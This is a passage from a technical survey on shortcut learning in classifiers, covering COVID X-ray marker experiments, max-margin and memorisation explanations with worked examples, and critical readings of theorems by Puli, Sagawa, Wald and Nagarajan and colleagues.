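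DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to turn COVID-19-negative X-rays into convincing positives and the reverse. It altered the markers and borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease. The classifiers' predictions changed accordingly. Because the generator had altered the markers and lungs together, the test could not show how much each contributed to the change.

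The researchers then swapped only the markers between two X-rays, one from a COVID-negative patient and one from a COVID-positive patient. The network's output for the negative patient rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale. Its estimate of the chance of COVID-19 therefore went from about one in a million to about even because of a label that has nothing to do with the patient's health. The output for the positive patient fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of nearly 99%, so the network was also using other evidence, or other shortcuts, in that image.

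Pasting anything into an X-ray might affect a network's output, so as a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size between the two images. None lowered the positive patient's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative patient's score more than the marker did. In a similar test on another image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive X-rays, and the output rose by about 6.5.

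An edit like this shows that a trained network relies on a feature. To show that the correlation in the training data caused the reliance, researchers have to change the correlation and retrain, as Zech and colleagues did with the pneumonia rates of two hospitals. Both experiments require researchers to suspect a particular feature first, and a heat map or an audit of the dataset is often the only practical way to start looking for one.

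## How a large-scale shortcut lowers the weight norm

Some of the models in the previous section, such as ResNet-50 and BERT, could have used the core feature much more than they did after standard training. One explanation is that gradient descent tends toward the max-margin classifier, which reaches the required margins with the smallest weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce a margin of 1, whether it is the core feature or a shortcut.

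### When the shortcut never fails

Suppose every example has two coordinates. The core coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut coordinate equals B times the label, with B = 10, so all examples lie at (1, 10) or (−1, −10). None contradicts the shortcut, so k is zero.

With a weight u on the core feature and v on the shortcut, every example has the margin u + 10v. The model can reach a margin of 1 using only the core feature, with weights (1, 0) and norm 1, or using only the shortcut, with weights (0, 0.1) and norm 0.1. In general, a contribution of s to the margin requires a weight of s on the core feature but only s/B on a shortcut of scale B. These weights add s² and s²/B² to the squared norm, respectively, so with B = 10 the shortcut adds one hundredth as much.

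Because the cost of a contribution grows with its square, the cheapest solution also takes a little from the core feature. It is the shortest vector whose product with (1, 10) is 1, and that vector points along (1, 10) itself:

w = (1, 10)/101 ≈ (0.0099, 0.099).

The core feature contributes 1/101 of the margin, about 1%, and the shortcut contributes the rest. For a new example of class +1 in which the shortcut has the wrong sign, (1, −10), the output is −0.98, so the classifier is wrong and almost as confident as before.

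Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the max-margin direction after a single step, because every example pulls the weights along (1, 10). Both features predict the label perfectly, so the preference for the shortcut comes from its larger scale. Dividing the shortcut coordinate by 10 before training would keep the same information in the data, but each feature would then contribute half of the margin.

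### One exception restores the core feature

If the training set also contains an example at (1, −10), where the shortcut points to the wrong label, the weights have to satisfy both u + 10v ≥ 1 and u − 10v ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives u ≥ 1, so the smallest possible weights are (1, 0). The max-margin classifier then gives the shortcut zero weight, and its norm is ten times as large as before.

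The max-margin classifier depends on which points occur, not how often, so one exception among a million examples has the same effect as half a million exceptions. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study this dataset of four points at (±1, ±B) as an abstract version of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. They regard the result as a paradox because the dataset seems to contain everything essential about the task, yet its max-margin classifier does not make the mistake that trained networks make.

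One reason is that gradient descent takes an extremely long time to approach the max-margin classifier on these four points, as a later section explains. The other is that real examples differ in more than two respects. A photograph of a gull in a forest also shows a particular posture, lighting and pattern of leaves, and a model can use such details to recognise that one photograph.

### How noise makes exceptions cheap

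We can include such details by giving each example i a noise vector eᵢ that is unrelated to its label yᵢ. We assume for now that the noise vectors of different examples are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero) and that each has squared length D. Adding (g/D)·yᵢeᵢ to the weights then raises the margin of example i by g, leaves every other margin unchanged, and adds g²/D to the squared norm. Memorisation therefore increases the norm only slightly when the noise vectors are long, for the same reason that the shortcut does when B is large.

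Let a be the core feature's contribution to the margin and s the shortcut's contribution on majority examples. On minority examples the shortcut contributes −s. If the classifier uses noise only on the k minority examples, and raises each of their margins by g, the conditions are

majority: a + s ≥ 1,

minority: a − s + g ≥ 1,

and the squared norm is a² + s²/B² + k·g²/D.

At the minimum, both conditions hold with equality, so s = 1 − a and g = 2s. The factor of 2 arises because the noise has to cancel the shortcut's contribution of −s and then supply the +s that a majority example would have had. Substituting g = 2s turns the squared norm into

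a² + c·s², with c = 1/B² + 4k/D and a + s = 1.

The number c is the cost of relying on the shortcut, including the memorised exceptions, when relying on the core feature costs 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = c·s, and therefore

core feature: c/(1 + c); shortcut: 1/(1 + c); squared norm: c/(1 + c).

With B = 10, k = 10 and D = 400, c is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The core feature contributes about 0.10 and the shortcut about 0.90. The squared norm is about 0.10, compared with 1 for the core feature alone, and about four-fifths of it comes from memorising the ten exceptions. Comparing only the weights would be misleading, because they are similar (0.099 on the core feature and 0.090 on the shortcut) but the shortcut's values are ten times as large.

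This classifier gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. A new minority example has noise that the classifier has not memorised, so its margin is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 and the classifier gets it wrong.

| B | k | D | c | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 400 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 400 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 400 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
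| 10 | 150 | 400 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The two features contribute equally when c = 1. A shortcut of large scale therefore dominates when D is more than about 4k. With B = 10 and D = 400, the contributions are equal at 99 exceptions. Increasing B helps the shortcut only up to a point, because fitting the exceptions still adds to the weight norm however large B is. The formula also covers the two earlier examples. With k = 0, the shortcut contributes 99%, and as D shrinks towards zero, c grows without limit and the core feature dominates.

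To keep the algebra short, the calculation allowed noise only on the minority examples, which is not quite what a max-margin classifier does. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analyse a related problem in which some classes are rare. They replace the products between examples by their expected values, effectively treating the noise vectors as orthogonal, and prove that the approximation error is small when there are many more dimensions than examples. Their solution gives every training example some noise weight. If we do the same in the example above, with 90 majority examples, the core feature contributes about 0.09 to a majority margin, the shortcut 0.70 and noise 0.21. The shortcut still contributes eight times as much as the core feature.

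Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared training with and without noise in simulations with p = 0.9 and B = 5. The model relied on the shortcut first in both cases. Without noise, it could fit the minority only by switching to the core feature, and it then classified new minority examples correctly. With noise, it memorised the minority and kept the shortcut. They also prove a version of this result for linear models as the number of examples grows. Their stated conditions require the number of noise coordinates to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of examples, but do not relate it to k. The calculation above suggests that a condition involving k is needed, because memorising many exceptions with few noise coordinates requires a larger weight norm than using the core feature.

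The noise doesn't have to be in separate coordinates. Nagarajan and colleagues passed images of handwritten digits through a fixed random layer, large enough to make the digits 0–4 linearly separable from 5–9. The norm of the max-margin classifier on these features grew with the number of training images. They don't prove why, but they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. Whatever the reason, this growth means that fitting a small minority without the shortcut requires a smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset without it, so using the shortcut for the majority lowers the norm.

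They call this gap a geometric skew and prove that it forces the max-margin classifier to use the shortcut. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority without the shortcut, divided by the norm needed to fit everything without it. When B = 1 and the core feature determines the label, the weight on the shortcut is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less. In their digit task, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on images with a reversed shortcut fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation between shortcut and label in training.

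### The theorem of Puli and colleagues

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut can dominate when the noise is random and only roughly orthogonal. In their data model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the shortcut's sign z agrees with it with probability p. Each example is

x = (B·z, y, δ),

where the second coordinate is the core feature and δ consists of d − 2 independent standard normal coordinates. The squared length of δ is about d, so d plays the role of D. The product of two such noise vectors is typically about √d in size, which is small compared with d but not zero.

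Their Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier on n training examples. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the conditions

0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k)

guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), that B·w_shortcut > w_core. In other words, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature does.

The margin on a new minority example is w_core − B·w_shortcut, which is negative, plus a noise term that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The classifier is therefore right on at most half of these examples. The minority examples in the training set still have margins of at least 1, so on each of them the noise term must outweigh the combined effect of the other two features.

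The proof compares the smallest possible norm when the shortcut contributes more than the core feature with the smallest possible norm when it doesn't. For the first case, it constructs a classifier with no weight on the core feature, a weight of about 1/B on the shortcut, and noise weights of about 2/d times the sum of the minority's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The dot product of this sum with a minority example's noise vector has size about d. For a majority example, the dot product is random, with size about √(kd), which is much smaller when d is much larger than k. The classifier can therefore memorise the minority without misclassifying the majority. Its squared norm is roughly 1/B² + 4k/d, the same as c in the worked example.

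The second case requires a lower bound on the norm of every classifier that favours the core feature. Convex duality provides one by turning the norm minimisation into a maximisation problem, where any permitted candidate gives a lower bound. The proof uses a candidate that combines the k minority examples with 9k majority examples, which for very large d gives a lower bound of about 6.6k/d on the squared norm. The constructed classifier's squared norm is below this bound once B is large enough to keep the term 1/B² small. The theorem requires k to be less than n/10 because the candidate uses 10k examples. The logarithm comes from controlling the noise of all n examples at once.

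Puli and colleagues conclude in a corollary that shortcut learning does not require overparameterisation, by which they mean having more parameters than training examples. If d = τn for some τ between 0 and 1, so that the linear model has fewer parameters than examples, the shortcut still dominates when B meets the theorem's condition and k is below both n/10 and τn/(C₁·log(3n)). This model still has enough parameters to memorise every exception, so it remains overparameterised by this article's broader definition. The corollary shows that the model needs to be able to memorise only the minority, not the whole dataset.

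The constants in the proof make the guarantee extremely narrow. C₂ is about 0.69, but C₁ is about 5.6 million. Taken literally, the corollary allows a single exception only in a dataset of more than about 100 million examples. Such constants often reflect the method of proof more than the phenomenon. In the worked example, which uses idealised noise, the outcome changes at about four noise dimensions per exception.

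### Does the theorem explain the experiment?

Puli and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear model trained on 1,000 examples, with d = 300, B = 10 and p = 0.9. They tested it on 1,000 new examples in which the correlation was reversed, so the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly and about 30% of new minority examples. A model that relied on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut would have scored 50% or more on both groups, so this one evidently used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the minority training examples.

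The paper attributes the result to the max-margin classifier, but its experiment does not meet the conditions of its theorem. The number of exceptions k is about 100, which makes d/k about 3. The condition on B holds easily, since B is 10 and only needs to exceed 0.69·√3 ≈ 1.2. But the condition on d would require about 4.5 billion dimensions.

Loose constants do not fully explain this mismatch. Even if the noise vectors were exactly orthogonal, the classifier constructed in the proof would have a squared norm of about 1/100 + 400/300 ≈ 1.34, more than the 1 needed to use the core feature alone. The formula from the worked example gives c ≈ 1.35, so the core feature should contribute 0.57 and the shortcut 0.43. A classifier with those contributions would correctly classify roughly 62% of new minority examples, about twice the observed figure. The true max-margin classifier probably relies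 more on the core feature, because 1,000 noise vectors cannot be orthogonal in 298 dimensions, and their overlap increases the norm needed for memorisation. In another run with d = 200, Puli and colleagues obtained 100% test accuracy, although the model still gave the shortcut some weight.

This is probably because training had not come close to the max-margin direction. The first gradient step from zero gives the shortcut about B(2p − 1) = 8 times as much weight as the core feature, and later steps correct this slowly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simple network, where the shortcut initially grows faster than the core feature exactly when the shortcut's strength times 2p − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength.

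Puli and colleagues point out that the final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, which rules out a model stuck at a high loss. But margins of about 20 are enough for a loss that low, so it does not show that the direction of the weights has settled. They also report that accuracy was still below chance after 100,000 epochs. This is inconclusive too, because convergence is logarithmic, and doubling the training from 50,000 epochs brings the weights only about 6% closer to the max-margin direction. The optimiser may also matter, since they used a variant of Adam in a related run and Adam can approach a different margin first.

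In that related run, d was 800 and training included a very weak penalty on weight size. Test accuracy was about 50%. With about eight noise dimensions per exception, the formula gives the shortcut a contribution of 0.66. This makes the max-margin explanation more plausible there, although the theorem's conditions are still far from met. They also trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples with d = 100, and its test accuracy stayed below 40% after 40,000 epochs. This extends the observation beyond linear models, but the network has about 20,000 weights and can memorise in ways the linear calculation does not cover.

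The theorem also assumes that the core feature has no noise. If the core feature is noisy, a classifier that relies on it has to memorise examples too. Sagawa and colleagues explain the preference for the shortcut by comparing how many examples each strategy must memorise, as the next section describes.

Puli and colleagues argue that training should seek equal margins on all examples instead of the largest minimum margin. In their data model, with fewer dimensions than examples, only the core feature can produce exactly equal margins. A later section examines the losses they designed for this. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that controlling the margins does not always remove the preference for the shortcut. They study a linear network on clusters of examples that vary around their centres, where the clusters that follow the shortcut are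 much larger than the others. As a penalty on large outputs grows, the balance between features approaches the one squared-error loss would produce, which still favours the large clusters.

Lim's formula for clusters with orthogonal centres can be applied to a case where each centre has length 1 and the variance within clusters is 1. Squared-error loss then gives a weight of 0.31 to the direction of a cluster with 45% of the data, but only 0.05 to that of a cluster with 5%. Without variation inside the clusters, both weights would be 1. Lim's and Puli's results are compatible because the core feature in Puli's data has the same strength in every example, whereas variation within Lim's clusters prevents a linear classifier from giving all examples the same margin.

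## How a cleaner shortcut saves memorisation

Core features in real data can be hard to extract. For example, reeds may hide half of a bird while water fills the rest of the photograph. A classifier that relies on the bird then has to memorise some training examples, possibly more than a classifier that relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) attribute shortcut learning in overparameterised models to this difference.

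### Little noise is not large scale

In their synthetic data, introduced in the first section, both features are noisy. If σ²_core and σ²_shortcut are the variances of their noise, the ratio

r = σ²_core / σ²_shortcut

compares how clearly the two features show their respective values. In the paper's main simulation, r is 100.

A shortcut with a high r has "low variance" only in the sense that its values lie close to their two means. Its overall variance can still be large. For example, a shortcut that is always +10 or −10 has no noise but an overall variance of 100. Multiplying a noisy feature by 10 also multiplies its noise by 10. A smaller weight then produces the same margin, but the feature has the wrong sign just as often.

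In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) define a feature's relative noise, R, as the standard deviation of its noise divided by its magnitude. They study wide two-layer networks trained with squared-error loss and prove that, at a certain point early in training, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_shortcut/R_core to the output on a majority example. If the shortcut's relative noise is a fiftieth of the core feature's, that contribution is at most about 0.03, compared with a target of +1 or −1. The bound requires the minority to be a vanishing share of the data, and it does not limit the contribution of a core feature that has no noise.

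### Counting the examples to memorise

In a training set of 3,000 examples, a core feature whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 has the wrong sign with probability 0.159, or on about 476 examples. A shortcut without noise has the wrong sign only on the minority. Relying on the shortcut therefore leaves fewer examples to memorise than relying on the core feature if the minority is 10% of the data (300 examples), but more if it is 20% (600 examples).

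This count is rough, because the max-margin classifier needs margins of 1 and not just correct signs, and because it can combine the two features. We can refine it by assuming again that the noise vectors of different examples are orthogonal and have squared length D. With a weight u on the core feature and v on the shortcut, the squared norm is

u² + v² + (1/D)·Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the amount by which the two features leave example i short of a margin of 1, or zero if they reach it. When the number of examples is much larger than D, the sum dominates, and the max-margin classifier is approximately the one with the smallest total squared shortfall. The table gives the result for a shortcut without noise and core noise of standard deviation 1. The last column is for comparison, and shows how often the most accurate predictor on the training distribution misclassifies new minority examples.

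| Minority share | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Minority error, max-margin classifier | Minority error, most accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 79% | 68% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 58% | 54% |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 39% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

The core feature overtakes the shortcut when the minority share is between 10% and 20%, which is consistent with the count, but the change is gradual. The terms u² and v² have little effect in this calculation, so multiplying the shortcut by 10 would leave the errors almost unchanged. In the previous section's example without core noise, the same change of scale could determine which feature dominated.

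### The theorem on noise features

Sagawa and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a linear model with explicit noise features. Each example has one core coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and N noise coordinates. Each noise coordinate has variance D/N, so as N grows, the squared length of the noise vector stays at about D, and the noise vectors of different examples become nearly orthogonal.

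The classifier's noise weights are a sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ. The paper defines example i as memorised if |αᵢ| is at least γ²/D for a chosen constant γ. The noise changes that example's margin by about |αᵢ|·D, so memorisation contributes at least about γ² to the margin. The proof of the main theorem sets γ² to 0.9.

Proposition 1 concerns classifiers that give the core feature no weight. At least one of them fits all the training data with a squared norm of at most

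γ₁² + γ₂·k/D,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The proof constructs it by giving the shortcut a weight of 1.3125. The shortcut's noise is so small that all its values lie within 0.2 of +1 or −1, so every majority example gets a margin of at least 1.05. A minority example gets −1.575 at worst, and a contribution of 2.61 from its noise lifts it above 1. Memorising one example in this way adds about 6.8/D to the squared norm, and only the k minority examples need it.

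Proposition 2 concerns classifiers that give the shortcut no weight. Every one of them that fits the training data has a squared norm of at least

γ₃·n/D,

where n is the total number of training examples and γ₃ is another constant. With core noise of standard deviation 1, the core feature has the wrong sign on about 16% of the examples in every group. No positive core weight can correct those examples, so the classifier has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset. Adding majority examples therefore raises the norm of a classifier that relies on the core feature, but not the norm of one that relies on the shortcut.

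The max-margin classifier may use both features, so the full proof has to cover every combination. It takes the norm of the classifier constructed for Proposition 1 as a ceiling and deduces that the max-margin classifier memorises at most one in 200 majority examples. It then derives a trade-off. Let δ be the share of majority examples that the classifier memorises and E its error on new minority examples. Apart from small corrections,

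Φ⁻¹(δ) + Φ⁻¹(E) ≥ −2/σ_core,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With the corrections, δ is at most 0.006, which corresponds to −2.51. If σ_core is 1, Φ⁻¹(E) must be at least 0.51, which puts E above two-thirds.

Theorem 1 guarantees, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3 for standard training once the number of noise features N is large enough. The bound also holds for reweighting, which gives minority examples a larger weight in the loss, because reweighting leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, as a later section explains. With N = 0, reweighted training on a large enough dataset has a worst-group error below 1/4. Reweighting makes the groups count equally, so the shortcut no longer helps to predict the label, and the best model weights are 2/σ²_core on the core feature and zero on the shortcut.

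The conditions for the error of 2/3 are extreme. The minority can be at most one example in 2,001 and must contain at least 100 examples, so the dataset needs more than 200,000 examples. At that size, the standard deviation of the shortcut's noise can be at most about 0.06, while that of the core feature must be at least 1, which makes r at least about 270. D can be at most the number of majority examples divided by 360,000, or about 0.56. The proof also requires the noise vectors to be so close to orthogonal that N must be around n¹², which is more than 10⁶³. Waterbirds, by comparison, has 4,795 training pictures, of which one in 20 belongs to the minority. The idealised calculation in the table suggests that much milder conditions are enough.

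### Larger models under reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size on image data by training increasingly large models with a loss that weighted every group equally. For CelebA, they used a ResNet-10, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the network's output, and trained a logistic regression on those. They used the same kind of random-feature model on 3,000 examples of their synthetic data, with p = 0.9.

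| Data | Lowest worst-group error of a model too small to fit the training data | Worst-group error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. The large models made most of their mistakes on the smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, although they had fitted every training example from those groups. The best small models still had worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds.

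A large model could have used the same rule as the small one and memorised the examples that the rule misclassified. It would then have had zero training error and roughly the small model's worst-group error. The large models evidently learned a different solution, and one possible reason is a bias towards memorising fewer examples.

The gap between small and large models depends on the reweighting. When the researchers trained the same models with the ordinary average loss, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, with little difference between model sizes. Reweighting therefore helps small models, but large ones lose most of that benefit. The experiments don't establish that large models are worse than small ones under standard training, and later evidence on size is mixed. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), for example, reports that larger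 models seemed more robust on small synthetic tasks.

Groups of real photographs may differ in ways other than the shortcut, such as how often their labels are wrong. The synthetic data exclude such differences, so they are better evidence about the cause. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise centred on zero, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error, and a large model had the lowest.

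They also varied the majority fraction (p) and the noise ratio (r) separately. With equal groups (p = 0.5), the large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Raising p increased the error of both small and large models, and made greater size more harmful. To vary r, they kept the core noise fixed and changed only the shortcut's noise, so that the best possible worst-group error stayed the same. As the shortcut became cleaner, small models hardly changed but large models became worse, and small models outperformed large ones only when r was at least 1. Greater size was harmful only when both p and r were high enough, as the memorisation account predicts. For a 10% minority, the idealised calculation gives an error of 58%, close to the simulated error of about 55%.

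The evidence for memorisation in these results is the gap between training and test error. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorisation inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For each group, it identified the channels (sets of filter weights) with the largest loss gradients on that group's training pictures and set up to three of them to zero. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points on the two majority groups and by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups, which corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels helped with particular training pictures more than with the group in general.

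This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. The network had fitted only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, so it had not memorised all the exceptions. Its accuracy was about 12 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for each of these groups, but less than 1.5 points lower for the majority groups, so some memorisation seems likely. But when a network misclassifies half of a group, many of that group's pictures are probably near its decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can change the prediction.

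### When fitting every example rules out invariance

Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier, so another training method might still fit all the data without relying on the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no method can do this reliably. Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the learner knows which examples came from which. Each example has the form

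x = y·μ_core + θ·y·μ_shortcut + noise,

where y is the label and the two vectors μ are perpendicular. The number θ gives the direction and strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label in an environment. It is 1 in one training environment and has some other value, θ₂, in the other. Wald and colleagues measure robust error, the error at the worst value of θ between −1 and 1.

The theorem starts with a positive margin γ, measured relative to the weight norm and the typical length of an example, and a target error ε. With more than 65 examples from each environment, and certain limits on γ and θ₂, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%. First, a particular method that need not fit all the training data has a robust error below ε. Second, averaging the examples, each multiplied by its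 label, gives a classifier that fits all the training data. Third, any classifier that fits all the training data with a margin of at least γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The reason is that the learner does not know the direction of μ_core in advance. The theorem draws both directions at random in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. Any part of the weight vector that is not a combination of training examples then has almost no effect on new predictions, so the classifier behaves like a weighted sum

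w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ.

The sum must include enough examples from the θ = 1 environment to give every example a positive margin. Each of these adds some of μ_shortcut as well as μ_core, so memorising them also strengthens the shortcut. If w is at least as closely aligned with μ_shortcut as with μ_core, the classifier's error is at least 1/2 when the correlation is reversed (θ = −1).

When ε is small enough, the vector μ_core is a suitable classifier because it fits every training example and ignores the shortcut. However, the learner cannot distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit the data with a similar or larger margin.

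The limits on γ and θ₂ narrow the result considerably. The largest γ that the theorem allows is 1/(4√N), where N is now the total number of examples. At that value, the theorem covers every θ₂, including a completely reversed correlation, only if the second environment has fewer than about 1/4,600 as many examples as the first. With environments of equal size, θ₂ must be above about −0.01, so the correlation can be absent from the second environment but at most very slightly reversed, and the shortcut must be considerably stronger than the core feature. The theorem also relies on random directions, but a pretrained network does not treat all directions alike, and its features may already favour the core feature.

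The successful method has two stages. The first uses half of the data to fit a separate classifier for each environment. The second uses the other half to choose only two weights, v₁ and v₂, for combining the classifiers. The combination must give positive examples the same average score in both environments, which in a large sample requires v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. If θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is −0.5, v₂ must be twice v₁, and the shortcut's contributions cancel while those of the core feature add up. Because the second stage fits only two numbers, it cannot memorise individual examples.

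Wald and colleagues simulated this setting with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, with θ equal to 1 and 0 respectively. Five existing training methods designed to ignore shortcuts, or to protect the worst group, were clearly more robust than standard training in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost most of this advantage. The two-stage method did not fit every example and remained robust. On Waterbirds, penalising the difference in missed positives between water and land backgrounds worked only until the model had about 1,000 random features, enough to fit all the training pictures. With the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20% at every size.

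### The objection from a perfect core feature

Nagarajan and colleagues object that a noisy core feature makes the shortcut informative, whereas in many real tasks the shortcut is not informative. Puli and colleagues raise the same objection to Sagawa's and Wald's settings. They say these settings cannot explain why standard training relies on a shortcut when the core feature determines the label.

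The objection is strong against Sagawa's account of standard training. With a 10% minority, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution gets about 54% of new minority examples wrong, almost the same as the simulated large models. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, it would get more than 99% wrong, so the theorem's 2/3 error rate is no worse than that predictor's. Memorisation is not needed to explain why a model would prefer the shortcut in this setting, but it does help explain why a large model still relies on the shortcut after reweighting, when the best predictor for the reweighted data would ignore it.

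The objection is weaker against Wald's result. The shortcut there adds some information, but it can be a negligible amount. The theorem holds for any target error, however small, and μ_core alone achieves that target. The obstacle is that the learner has too few examples to identify the core direction, which could also be true when the core feature has no noise.

Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut need not be less noisy than the core feature. They suggest that an accurate classifier based on the core feature might exist but require a large weight norm, as in the previous section.

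## How group imbalance misleads even on easy tasks

Noise in the core feature explains some failures, but classifiers also depend on shortcuts when the core feature is perfectly reliable. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of tasks easy enough that standard training ought to succeed, and studied what still pushes a linear classifier towards the shortcut. They found two causes, both resulting from the majority group outnumbering the minority group.

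### Five conditions for an easy task

Each condition excludes a simpler explanation for the failure:

| Condition | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The core feature alone always determines the label. | The core feature is noisy, and the shortcut supplies information that it lacks. |
| The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing. | The test examples are harder, for example because something hides part of each animal. |
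| Within each class, the core feature and the shortcut are independent. | The two features fit together in training, for example by always adding up to the label, so a classifier that uses both gets a wider margin. |
| In training, the shortcut is a single number, either +B or −B. | Many weak shortcuts combine into a perfect one. |
| The core feature and the shortcut occupy separate coordinates of the input. | The classifier picks up the shortcut because the input mixes it with the core feature. |

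In all of these tasks, a linear classifier can separate the classes using the core feature, so the core feature is not too complicated to learn either.

Many weak shortcuts can combine into a strong one. If 1,000 independent features each agree with the label 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong less than once in a billion examples, so the training set has effectively no minority group where the vote is wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues added a channel of weakly predictive pixels to images of handwritten digits, and the network's accuracy fell to zero when every added pixel pointed to the wrong label.

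A shortcut that has no correlation with the label can still cause failures if an input coordinate mixes it with the core feature. Suppose the core feature c equals the label, the shortcut s is +0.5 or −0.5 at random, and the input is (c, c + s). The second coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so the max-margin classifier uses it too, with weights (0.8, 0.4). Its output for class +1 is 1.2 + 0.4s, so it misclassifies these inputs if s falls below −3 at test time. An experiment on CIFAR-10 produced a similar failure by adding a line to one colour channel of every picture. When the line was made brighter at test time, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%. When that channel contained only the line and not the photograph, accuracy did not fall.

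### Geometric skew

The four-point dataset in the section on scale meets all five conditions, and its max-margin classifier does not use the shortcut. Real images differ because of the geometric skew described in that section, where using the core feature to fit only the minority takes a much smaller weight norm than using it to fit the whole dataset.

Let N_min and N_all be these two norms, and κ the ratio N_min/N_all. Besides the lower bound on the shortcut weight, w, given earlier for B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove an upper bound, so that approximately

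1 − 2√κ ≤ w ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The upper bound on w comes from the minority examples. The shortcut lowers their margins by w, so the core feature has to supply a margin of 1 + w, which takes a norm of at least (1 + w)·N_min. The max-margin classifier's norm cannot exceed N_all, because using the core feature alone would then give a smaller norm. Therefore 1 + w is at most 1/κ.

The proof of the lower bound starts with a classifier in which the shortcut supplies a margin of 1 on the majority. On the minority, the core feature has to cancel the shortcut and still supply a margin of 1, so it needs twice the minority's solution, and the classifier's squared norm is 1 + 4·N_min². A classifier with a smaller shortcut weight w needs at least 1 − w from the core feature on every example, which takes a norm of at least (1 − w)·N_all. If N_all is large, comparing the two norms gives w ≥ 1 − 2κ, which is stronger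 than the theorem's bound. The full theorem also requires that the minority's solution not misclassify the majority.

With κ = 0.01, as in the earlier example, the lower bound is 0.8 and the upper bound of 99 is uninformative. With κ = 0.9, the lower bound of −0.90 is uninformative, but the upper bound is 0.11, so reversing the shortcut reduces a margin of 1 to no less than 0.78. For κ between 0.25 and 0.5, the theorem allows any weight from 0 to 1. Nagarajan and colleagues say they intend the bounds to illustrate the effect of the skew, not to be numerically tight.

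The theorem assumes that the norm grows with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth in the digits, in two classes of CIFAR-10 and in a table of health data. The evidence is less direct for deep networks, where they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this distance kept growing with the size of the dataset when they held the learning rate fixed, but stopped growing when the rate decayed during training.

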